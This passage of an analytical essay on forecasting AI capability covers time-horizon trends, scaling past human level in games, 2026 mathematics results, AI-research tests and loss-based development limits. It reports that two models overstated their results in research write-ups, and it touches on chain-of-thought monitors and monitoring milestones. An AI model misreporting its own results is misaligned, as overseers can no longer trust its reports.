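These figures are crude because each curve passes through only two points and the 80% values lie far below the shorter of the two, though the October value matches Naam's. Measured growth depends heavily on the standard of reliability. The 80% horizon hardly moved, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is fairly close to the benchmark trend.

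One possible reason is that some tasks fail whatever their length, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool breaks. If 15% of tasks fail this way, a model's success rate can't exceed 85%, and to reach 80% it must succeed at 94% of the rest. With October's curve, this would shorten the 80% horizon about eightfold and the 50% horizon by less than half. Naam adjusts for such failures, but the 80% horizon is sensitive to the size of the adjustment. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may hand over harder kinds of work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

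METR warned of much of this gap in its published caveats. Its human times come from people new to the task, like a freelancer or a new employee, and someone who knows the project would be faster. Naam cites estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR also describes its tasks as much cleaner than real jobs and reports that models do worse on messier ones. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these defects, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. The tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom penalize mistakes and rarely limit resources, and the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group.

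I think Witkin goes too far. OpenAI's researchers did not choose their work to suit an evaluator, yet models' success on two-to-four-hour tasks from that work doubled in seven months. The benchmark trend correctly predicted that models would handle longer tasks, and it predicted how fast the 50% horizon would grow to within a factor of two. But it was a poor guide to the level of capability, which employers need to know. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

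## Testing whether progress changes once AI passes human experts

The most common argument for a ceiling at human level is that models learn from text mostly written by people. A model that learned to continue this text perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included. The text contains more ordinary work than expert work, and nothing better than the best experts have produced. On this view, a model that has caught up with the experts can't improve further by imitation.

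A separate problem is that developers rely on human judges to grade answers no program can check, and these judges become less reliable as the work gets better than their own. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 90% of the time when both are ordinary, but 55% of the time when both are excellent (invented figures). A majority vote of three judgments is then right 97% of the time for ordinary answers, but it takes about 270 judgments to reach 95% for excellent ones. If judges prefer a persuasive mistake to a correct answer, collecting more judgments makes the training worse.

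Problems also get harder at the frontier of a field, because people have already solved the easier ones. For example, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that ten times the computing power was associated with a success rate about 43 percentage points higher in BP's exploratory offshore drilling. But at a fixed level of computing, the rate fell by about 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. At those rates, BP had to roughly double its computing every year to keep its success rate constant. AI progress could likewise seem to slow at the frontier even if AI's ability kept growing at the same pace.

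### What a model can learn from human text

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a predictor who sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. Scientists copy the results in a paper from their experiment, while a predictor has to foresee them. A writer may spend hours on a verse that a model must predict one token at a time, with a small, fixed amount of computation for each. Predicting someone's mistakes can also require more skill than that person has.

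If this is right, the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level. Several commenters on the post accepted that conclusion but disputed the reasoning, partly because the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to the loss a real network will reach. Another said the question was academic by 2024, since developers were also training models with RL and synthetic data.

The conclusion seems correct but doesn't help much with forecasting. Training may barely reward a model for learning a rare, hard inference, because doing so hardly changes the average loss. Some predictions, such as the prime factors of a large number, are probably out of reach in the time a model has for one token. Better prediction also doesn't automatically produce better work. A model that could predict the results of experiments would still write mediocre text if asked to continue a mediocre essay.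 GPT-2 small predicted text better than people do, but it wasn't superhuman at much else.

Pooling the work of many people is a more measurable way to outdo each of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* with game records from the chess website Lichess. From about a billion games, they kept only those by players below a chosen rating and trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next character of the record. They did not give the models the board state, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and forfeited any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

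The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500, but only at a low temperature. At this setting, a model nearly always chooses its most probable move instead of sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities. This works like a majority vote. Suppose 40% of weak players find the right move in a critical position and the rest are spread evenly over ten bad ones. A model that has learned these frequencies will find the right move 40% of the time if it samples, and every time if it chooses the most probable move. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders.

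The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players choose more similar moves, which leaves fewer independent errors to cancel. Their measure of move variety fell as the rating cap rose, though it covers only common positions. But the two models that did surpass their players also stopped near 1,500, so that may be the limit for a small network that plays without seeing the board. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

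Learning from a stronger player helps. Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on Stockfish's evaluations of positions, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on Lichess without looking ahead, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). That model was larger and received the board position as input, so the comparison is loose.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further ways a model can outdo its sources, and studies them using invented facts about fictional people and places. It first confirms the voting effect. When each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% correctly, because the experts' wrong answers varied while the right one recurred. A model can also benefit when experts write mostly about what they know, even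 if people outside the field share a misconception. And it can combine facts when no single expert knows them all, for example by taking a person's birthplace from one source and the language spoken there from another.

None of these methods can correct a mistake that the experts share, because the mistake is then the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert. Training on human text could therefore plausibly produce a model that knows more than any one person and makes fewer slips, but there is less reason to expect major discoveries from it. RL with automatic checks is more promising for discoveries, because a program can reward a winning move, working code or a valid proof even if no person would have found it.

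### Scaling laws in games

Board games are the cleanest test of training without human examples or judges. DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with random play and learns by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. A network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a search looks ahead from those suggestions, and training shifts the network's suggestions toward the moves the search ranks highest.

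*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) applied this method to Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions during training. To rate the versions, Jones had them play each other 1,024 times per pairing, and fixed the top of the scale with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 Elo with each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. The rating never jumped suddenly, as it might have if the networks had discovered a key insight.

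This design also tests what happens when the problem gets harder. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board took about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Larger boards shifted the line toward more compute, but one slope fitted all the boards, and the results on small boards predicted those on larger ones.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar lines for Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row in which players also rotate parts of the board. They trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes, with six random seeds for each setup. They express the result as a power law in playing strength γ, which determines the expected score of player i against player j:

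γ ∝ C^α and expected score = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength γ, so if strength follows a power law in compute with exponent α, Elo rises in a straight line by 400α points for each tenfold increase in compute. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, even though players have at most seven moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. In Connect Four, Elo stopped following the line only when the networks came within about 10 Elo of a perfect solver. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* extends this approach to single-player tasks by treating two agents' results on the same tasks as a match. It also fits Elo as a straight line in the logarithm of compute.

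The records of real chess and Go programs cover a far wider range of strength, including the human range:

| Evidence | Elo gained per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, Jones | about 500 | 70% | Straight until perfect play |
| Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros | about 220 | 59% | Straight until close to perfect play |
| Chess programs, 1957 to 2019, Thompson and colleagues | 242 | 60% | One straight line fitted throughout |
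| Go programs since 1990, Thompson and colleagues | 246 | 60% | One straight line fitted throughout |

A simple model produces a slope in the same range. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares its results with this slope because a steeper one means that extra compute helps more than extra independent attempts would.

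### Does any of these curves bend at human strength?

Neither of the AlphaZero studies rated human players, but human strength must lie somewhere between random and perfect play. The trend line therefore has to pass it, and neither study found a bend along the way. On boards this small, good human players may be close to perfect, which would leave little room above them. The programs also learned nothing from people, so there was no particular reason for their progress to slow at human strength. The results show that learning can continue smoothly past that level when the rules supply the reward, but they aren't evidence about models trained on human text.

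Chess history includes far more play above human level, but the evidence is less controlled. Thompson and colleagues followed 31 programs from novice strength to an Elo of more than 3,500, about 665 points above the highest rating any person has achieved. Computing power rose by a factor of about 100 million and accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The ratings before 2006 come from games against people, and the later ones come from championships between computers, because by then people were no longer useful opponents. The measurement method therefore changed almost exactly where a bend at human level would appear. Algorithms also improved over the same period, so the slope includes some of their effect. Ratings typically differed from the fitted line by about 180 points in chess and 400 in Go, enough to hide a modest change of slope.

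Any Elo curve flattens once play is perfect, because there are no mistakes left to remove. In chess, draws can flatten the curve earlier. If a stronger program wins 10% of its games against a rival and draws the rest, it scores 55%, which is a lead of only 35 points. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 positions per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added just 137 points. Its rating was already above the best human rating before that increase, insofar as ratings from different pools are comparable. Draws and the shrinking value of looking further ahead would explain the small gain just as well as a slowdown past human level would.

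A poor choice of measure can also make progress appear to slow. By the Elo formula, a program 665 points above the world champion should score 97.9% against the champion. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 points, a hundred times the compute would raise that score to 99.9%. Games against people would then show almost no progress, even though the new program would score 94% against the old one.

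Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this point in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare a leading developer with one whose effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly. The gap between the two eventually closes on any score with a maximum, but it keeps widening on a measure that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, as Elo does before perfect play. They say the right measure depends on what users value. A budget smartphone is already more than enough for someone who wants to beat a world champion, but the developer of a rival program still cares about every Elo point.

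### How game programs fail in other ways

In some games, larger networks stop getting stronger before they reach perfect play. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), strength at checkers and at Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point. It then abruptly began to fall, although a line fitted to the smaller networks would have predicted further gains. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the cause.

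Neumann and Gros trace the failure to the structure of these games. Players remove pieces as both games go on, so games end in a fairly small set of positions that recur often. Larger networks learned these easy endings better but forgot some of what they had learned about openings, which matter more for winning. The largest Oware network's average loss kept improving during training while its predictions for early positions got worse. This explanation is incomplete, since leaving late positions out of the training data does not solve the problem.

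Go programs have a different weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect. The opponent loses to amateurs, but human experts have copied its method to beat several superhuman programs.

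Elo can't represent this triangle because it rates players on a single scale, so if A is expected to beat B and B is expected to beat C, A is also expected to beat C. KataGo is far stronger than any person against ordinary opponents. Its training had rarely, if ever, produced the positions in which it fails, so its average results didn't reveal this weakness.

More search helps KataGo only slowly. The attacker's win rate fell from 97% when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move to 72% when it examined 10 million. If KataGo's odds kept improving at that rate, it would need tens of millions of times more search than the 10 million positions to win 99% of these games. That extrapolation rests on two data points, but it shows how unreliable an AI can be even when it is superhuman on average.

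Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to the program's training data. This stopped the original attacker, but a retrained one still won 56% of games when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a program that beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of that program's compute won 81% of games when the program searched less but was still superhuman. Replacing the network with a transformer did not help either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because playing only copies of itself does little to push a program to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

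This means average performance can pass human level smoothly while performance in unusual cases stays below that of an amateur. Forecasts for work where one bad failure would be very damaging need a separate measure of worst-case performance.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Research mathematics is a better test of open-ended work, since nobody has a perfect solver and many problems had remained unsolved despite people's attempts. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or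 made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, gives a wider count. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

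Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A higher share would have been a reason to discount the AI results, because a counterexample can be found by searching through many cases, while a proof has to cover all of them.

Some of the proofs also contain new ideas. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no practical algorithm can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction. AI could hardly have produced such a construction by averaging out the errors in human work. In mathematics, at least,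 neither training on human text nor the difficulty of the remaining problems stopped AI at the level of the best experts.

The sudden burst of solutions could have come from a smaller jump in ability. Mathematicians had built up a stock of open problems over many decades, and a model that becomes good enough can solve all the ones within its reach almost at once. If the same model tried the remaining 3,600 or so problems again with the same budget, it would probably solve far fewer. The monthly count would fall sharply even though the model's ability hadn't changed, so a future drop in famous results would be weak evidence of a plateau.

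### Models as AI researchers

Tests of AI research have gone much worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

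In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the agents' results.

Models can speed up research without being able to run a project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) judged that most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this thoroughly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The judgment is compatible with the failures, because a researcher who chooses the question and hands over the coding can benefit a great deal from an assistant that would choose questions badly.

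### What separates mathematics from AI research

The obvious difference is that a computer can check a proof. That fits the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the verdict depended on expert judgment. It explains Epoch AI's result less well, because the benefit of a new training method can also be measured, and Epoch AI could state to the percentage point how far each model fell short.

The cost of each check is probably more important there. A model can reject a bad step in a proof by reasoning or by running a proof checker, which costs almost nothing, but it has to run an experiment to find out whether a training method works. If each experiment costs $50 and the budget is $5,000 (invented figures), the model gets 100 attempts, and random variation between training runs will make some bad ideas look good. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one. The same limits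 apply to RL, which needs many graded attempts, so labs can train models on proofs much more cheaply than on long research projects.

Taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, may also matter. In a maths problem, a mathematician has already chosen the question and stated exactly what would count as an answer, whereas in open-ended research the model has to decide what to try, when to give up and whether a result is interesting. The exaggerated write-ups suggest that the models were poor judges of their own work, and METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful. But these tests don't distinguish poor taste from a shortage of experiments. Giving models 100 times the experimental budget would help tell them apart, because a model that lacked only data should then catch up with the human method.

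Part of the contrast between the mathematics and research results comes from the number of problems attempted. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 91% of its mathematics problems, but the other 9% drew the attention. The two research studies together posed only three tasks, and a model with a 9% success rate would fail all three about 75% of the time. This comparison is slightly too generous to the models, because human researchers had already completed the research tasks, while nobody had solved the mathematics problems. Still, three tasks are far too few to show that models have reached a limit in research.

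### Progress over time or a scaling law?

Neither group of results is a scaling law. The mathematics results show what one model could do in October 2026 and how many problems were solved within six months. OpenAI has not published that model's training compute, or how smaller models trained the same way perform on the same 4,000 problems. It has published the loss of a recent model with major results in mathematics, but a single data point is not enough to fit a curve. The research tests compare a few models from different companies, and these models also differ in RL, tools and knowledge of earlier work.

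The results still show that models trained largely on human text can exceed the best experts at research mathematics. They leave open how much more compute the next 9% of problems would take, and whether a tenfold increase in compute would improve performance as much above human level as it did below.

OpenAI could measure this by training models of several sizes with the same recipe and the same RL, giving them the same number of tokens per problem, and recording what share of the 4,000 problems each one solves. The smaller models would probably solve almost none, so the list would also need easier problems with recent solutions that the models had not seen. If the results formed a straight line in Elo or log-odds, from student exercises to problems that every expert had failed to solve, they would be the first real evidence outside games that scaling keeps improving models at the same rate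 past human level. A comparable test for AI research would need dozens of unpublished methods instead of one, and each attempt would require thousands of dollars of experiments.

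## Writing a forecast or setting a threshold, and how earlier ones did

A forecaster who has chosen a curve still has to turn it into a claim that could prove false. This takes five steps:

1. Name the task, the success rate, the budget and the judge. "AI will do software engineering by 2028" is too vague to fail. "An agent will finish half of these month-long projects, for less than an engineer's monthly pay, in the opinion of the engineers who set them" can fail.
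2. Project compute and efficiency separately, then multiply them to get effective compute. A single trend line through past models hides which of the two drove progress, and one may run out before the other.
3. Choose the loss or capability curve by testing candidates on results left out of the fit. Epoch AI did this for capability measures, but only up to six months ahead, so a two-year forecast should keep every curve that did about as well as the best one.
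4. Widen the range to allow for differences between what the curve measures and the named task. The error bars on a fit cover only the scatter around the curve, so past misses are a better guide to the width.
5. Give a probability, and name a result that would refute the forecast well before its final date.

Few published forecasts include the last step. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applies it to Anthropic's prediction, which it predicts will be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It says that by early 2027, AI systems might instead make research engineering inside AI companies about twice as fast, and succeed more often than not at tasks that would take an engineer without much context a full work day. It also raises the question of what probability Anthropic had in mind, since only some of the company's statements sound like more than 50%.

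### A worked example

Suppose the task is a software project inside an AI lab that takes a skilled engineer a month, or about 167 hours, and the question is when an agent will finish half of such projects. A simple forecast from time horizons is

T = d · log₂(G·P/H)

where T is the waiting time, P is the length of the project, H is the current 50% horizon on METR's tasks and d is its doubling time. G is the number of times longer the horizon is on METR's tasks than on the lab's own work. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the lab's projects were just like METR's tasks, G would be 1, and half of them would succeed about 7 months after GPT-6 Astra.

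The table changes one input at a time:

| Step | Range tried | Months until half the projects succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the current horizon | 17 to 92 hours | 3 to 12 |
| Projecting compute and efficiency | Effective compute grows at 1.5 to 0.5 times the recent rate | 5 to 15 |
| Mapping METR's tasks to the lab's work | G from 1 to 18 | 7 to 22 |

The first range comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The second range assumes that the doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate of effective compute. The upper value of G compares the 40-hour horizon with the 2.2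 hours that OpenAI's October success rates imply for its own research tasks.

The mapping contributes the most uncertainty. It also magnifies errors in the trend, because a larger G leaves more doublings. If effective compute grows at half the recent rate, the wait is 15 months with G at 1 and 45 months with G at 18. Measuring the horizon directly on the lab's own projects would remove G from the calculation, which would help more than refining the trend line again.

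OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours in October 2026. Even the slowest version of this forecast implies that they will pass 50% by about August 2027. If they are still below 50% at the end of 2027, all the dates in the forecast's range are too early.

### How earlier extrapolations did

In December 2020, the researcher Lukas Finnveden plotted the GPT-3 models' benchmark scores against the loss that the 2020 scaling laws predicted for each model, then extended the curves. Near-maximum scores appeared to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and Finnveden thought 100,000 to a million times was more likely if labs simply scaled up the same methods. Better software might cut the compute needed by a factor of ten. GPT-4 used only about 65 times GPT-3's compute, and according to OpenAI, models had largely saturated the GPT-3-era benchmarks by about that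 point.

With the allowance for software, Finnveden's lower bound was about 100 times GPT-3's compute, quite close to the actual figure. The central estimate was too high by a factor of more than 100. Some of that error came from the inputs, because labs learned to train on more and better text. The rest came from the mapping, because the curves described GPT-3 without the later training that helps a model use what it has learned. Finnveden also thought that near-perfect scores would probably not be enough to automate most economic activity, and GPT-4 confirmed this.

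Forecasts of mathematics scores were further off. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems on which models then scored about 7%. Their median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but Google's Minerva reached 50% that month. Minerva was a version of PaLM, which scored about 9% by itself. Further training on mathematical text raised that to 34%, and choosing the most common of many answers raised it to 50%. The forecast was therefore reasonable for a plain pretrained model, but it didn't account for the gains from further training and from generating many answers.

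Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad went wrong in a similar way. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at about 2% on average, and AI experts put it at about 9%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 with reasoning models, which did not exist when the forecasters answered. A forecaster who knew exactly how much pretraining compute future models would use could still have made the same mistake.

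Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates the compute at which a model could pass for a human expert, is harder to score because most of its dates, including 2030, are still in the future. Epoch's interactive model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a 57% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2084, with a median date of 2029. Transformative AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, but the model had given that outcome a 90% chance, so its score suffers very little.

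The forecast's inputs can already be checked. Epoch AI put the cost of the largest training run at $61 million in 2023 and expected spending to roughly triple each year, reaching about $1.6 billion in 2026. That would buy more than 6 × 10^26 FLOP even at 2023 prices. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the forecast overestimated the compute in a single run at one leading lab, though other labs may have run larger ones. Epoch AI had raised its estimate of spending growth in October 2023, from 34–91% a year to 146–246%.

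These input errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the mapping. Effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year at first, because spending triples each year, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and chips get cheaper. At that rate, each tenfold increase in the compute requirement delays the date by about a year, and the requirement is uncertain by more than ten orders of magnitude. The delays get longer once spending nears its assumed limit as a share of the world economy, which is why the 90% date is as late as 2084.

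An input error usually shows up within a year or two, when labs train the next models, but a mapping error can go unnoticed until an ability appears earlier than forecast or fails to appear. Forecasters therefore get fewer chances to correct mapping errors.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its dates have since moved in both directions:

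| Update | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 | More weight on physical limits |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster trend and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates | New methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress |

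An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is higher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. 一色 explains in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December dates are representative values from a model that added constraints such as electricity shortages, slow data-center construction and limited chip supply.

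The April revision changed both the trend and the mapping from time horizon to capability. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo cut the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

To compare the two changes, suppose that the 80% horizon was one hour and that it keeps growing exponentially (the group's model lets growth accelerate). Reaching three work-years then takes about 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one work-year shortens this by only 6 more months. An error in the doubling time affects every doubling, while a threefold error in the requirement adds or removes 1.6 doublings.

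However, the requirement is even less certain than a threefold revision suggests. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They came to prefer a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. To use invented numbers, if the uplift is 1.5 today, the excess over 1 doubles every six months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 5, then the excess must grow from 0.5 to 4, which would take 18 months. This method avoids the time horizon, but forecasters still have to choose the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder.

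The November update relies most heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which matches 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74). The same conversion turns METR's range into 1.2 to 2.4 times, so the estimate is compatible with AI having a small or a very large effect on research.

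Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group's simple extrapolations now predict a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The full model's median is February 2027 when it keeps only simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median is later if those histories must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. All six authors expect the milestone in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down.

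METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers one alternative, that Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. On the public ECI, each lab's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change.

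This explanation fits the public data well, but METR saw internal evidence that outsiders have not. If the explanation is right, forecasts in which AI research keeps speeding itself up lose much of their support. The faster trend would remain, though, and under the group's simplest extrapolation, which assumes no further acceleration, a superhuman AI researcher is still likely by the end of 2027. That result depends on where human researchers fall on the group's scale of research taste (skill at choosing what to try), so the mapping problem applies here too.

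The original *AI 2027* scenario shows how large that problem is. Lifland and colleagues read METR's estimate as showing that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. Yet Naam estimates that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. If both are roughly right, the scenario was wrong about how long a task AI must be able to complete before it speeds up research.

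The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that people should have made much of this revision months earlier, based on what the labs were already saying. A forecast that moves by years within twelve months probably started with too narrow a range. The November forecast can at least be tested early. If METR repeats its assessment in mid-2027 and finds that AI still speeds up progress by only 1.7 times, the versions with strong feedback will be hard to defend.

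### Pachocki's proposal

A limit on AI development also depends on a forecast, because it makes sense only if models beyond the limit are likely to have abilities or risks that earlier ones lack. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such limits partly on pretraining loss. The post in which OpenAI published its loss curve links these values to abilities:

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | What Pachocki associates with it |
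|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that loss stays informative when benchmarks saturate and when AI does more of the research. Loss also gives warning of abilities that nobody is testing for. The mathematics results came suddenly, after OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

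Under the proposal, developers would agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range, and how to attack the arguments for their safety, before anyone first uses them. Developers would also set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehavior in a model's written reasoning.

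Pachocki made the associations in the table after seeing the abilities, and stresses that nobody could have predicted them from the numbers. OpenAI's models improved in many ways as their loss fell, so release dates would sort most of these abilities about as well as perplexity does. Nothing in the record shows that 0.76 matters more than 0.80 or 0.72. A better test would be to check whether another lab's model that reaches 0.76 on the same text, with similar RL, solves comparable problems.

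The expectation for 0.68–0.70 was stated in advance, but it doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made this complaint about the strong scaling hypothesis. This vagueness matters less for a limit than for a forecast, since not knowing what a stronger model will do can itself be a reason for caution. But it makes the position of the limit nearly arbitrary.

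Labs may have little time to agree on a threshold. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the rate of decline that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, loss would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. At the pre-2026 rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and more than two years to reach 0.68.

### Comparing loss across labs

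A common limit needs a measure that is comparable across labs, and loss per token isn't comparable when the labs' tokens differ in length. Suppose one lab's model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes, while another's has a loss of 0.70 nats per token and its tokens average 3.2 bytes. The first model predicts the text better, at 0.289 bits per byte against 0.316 for the second, even though its loss per token is higher.

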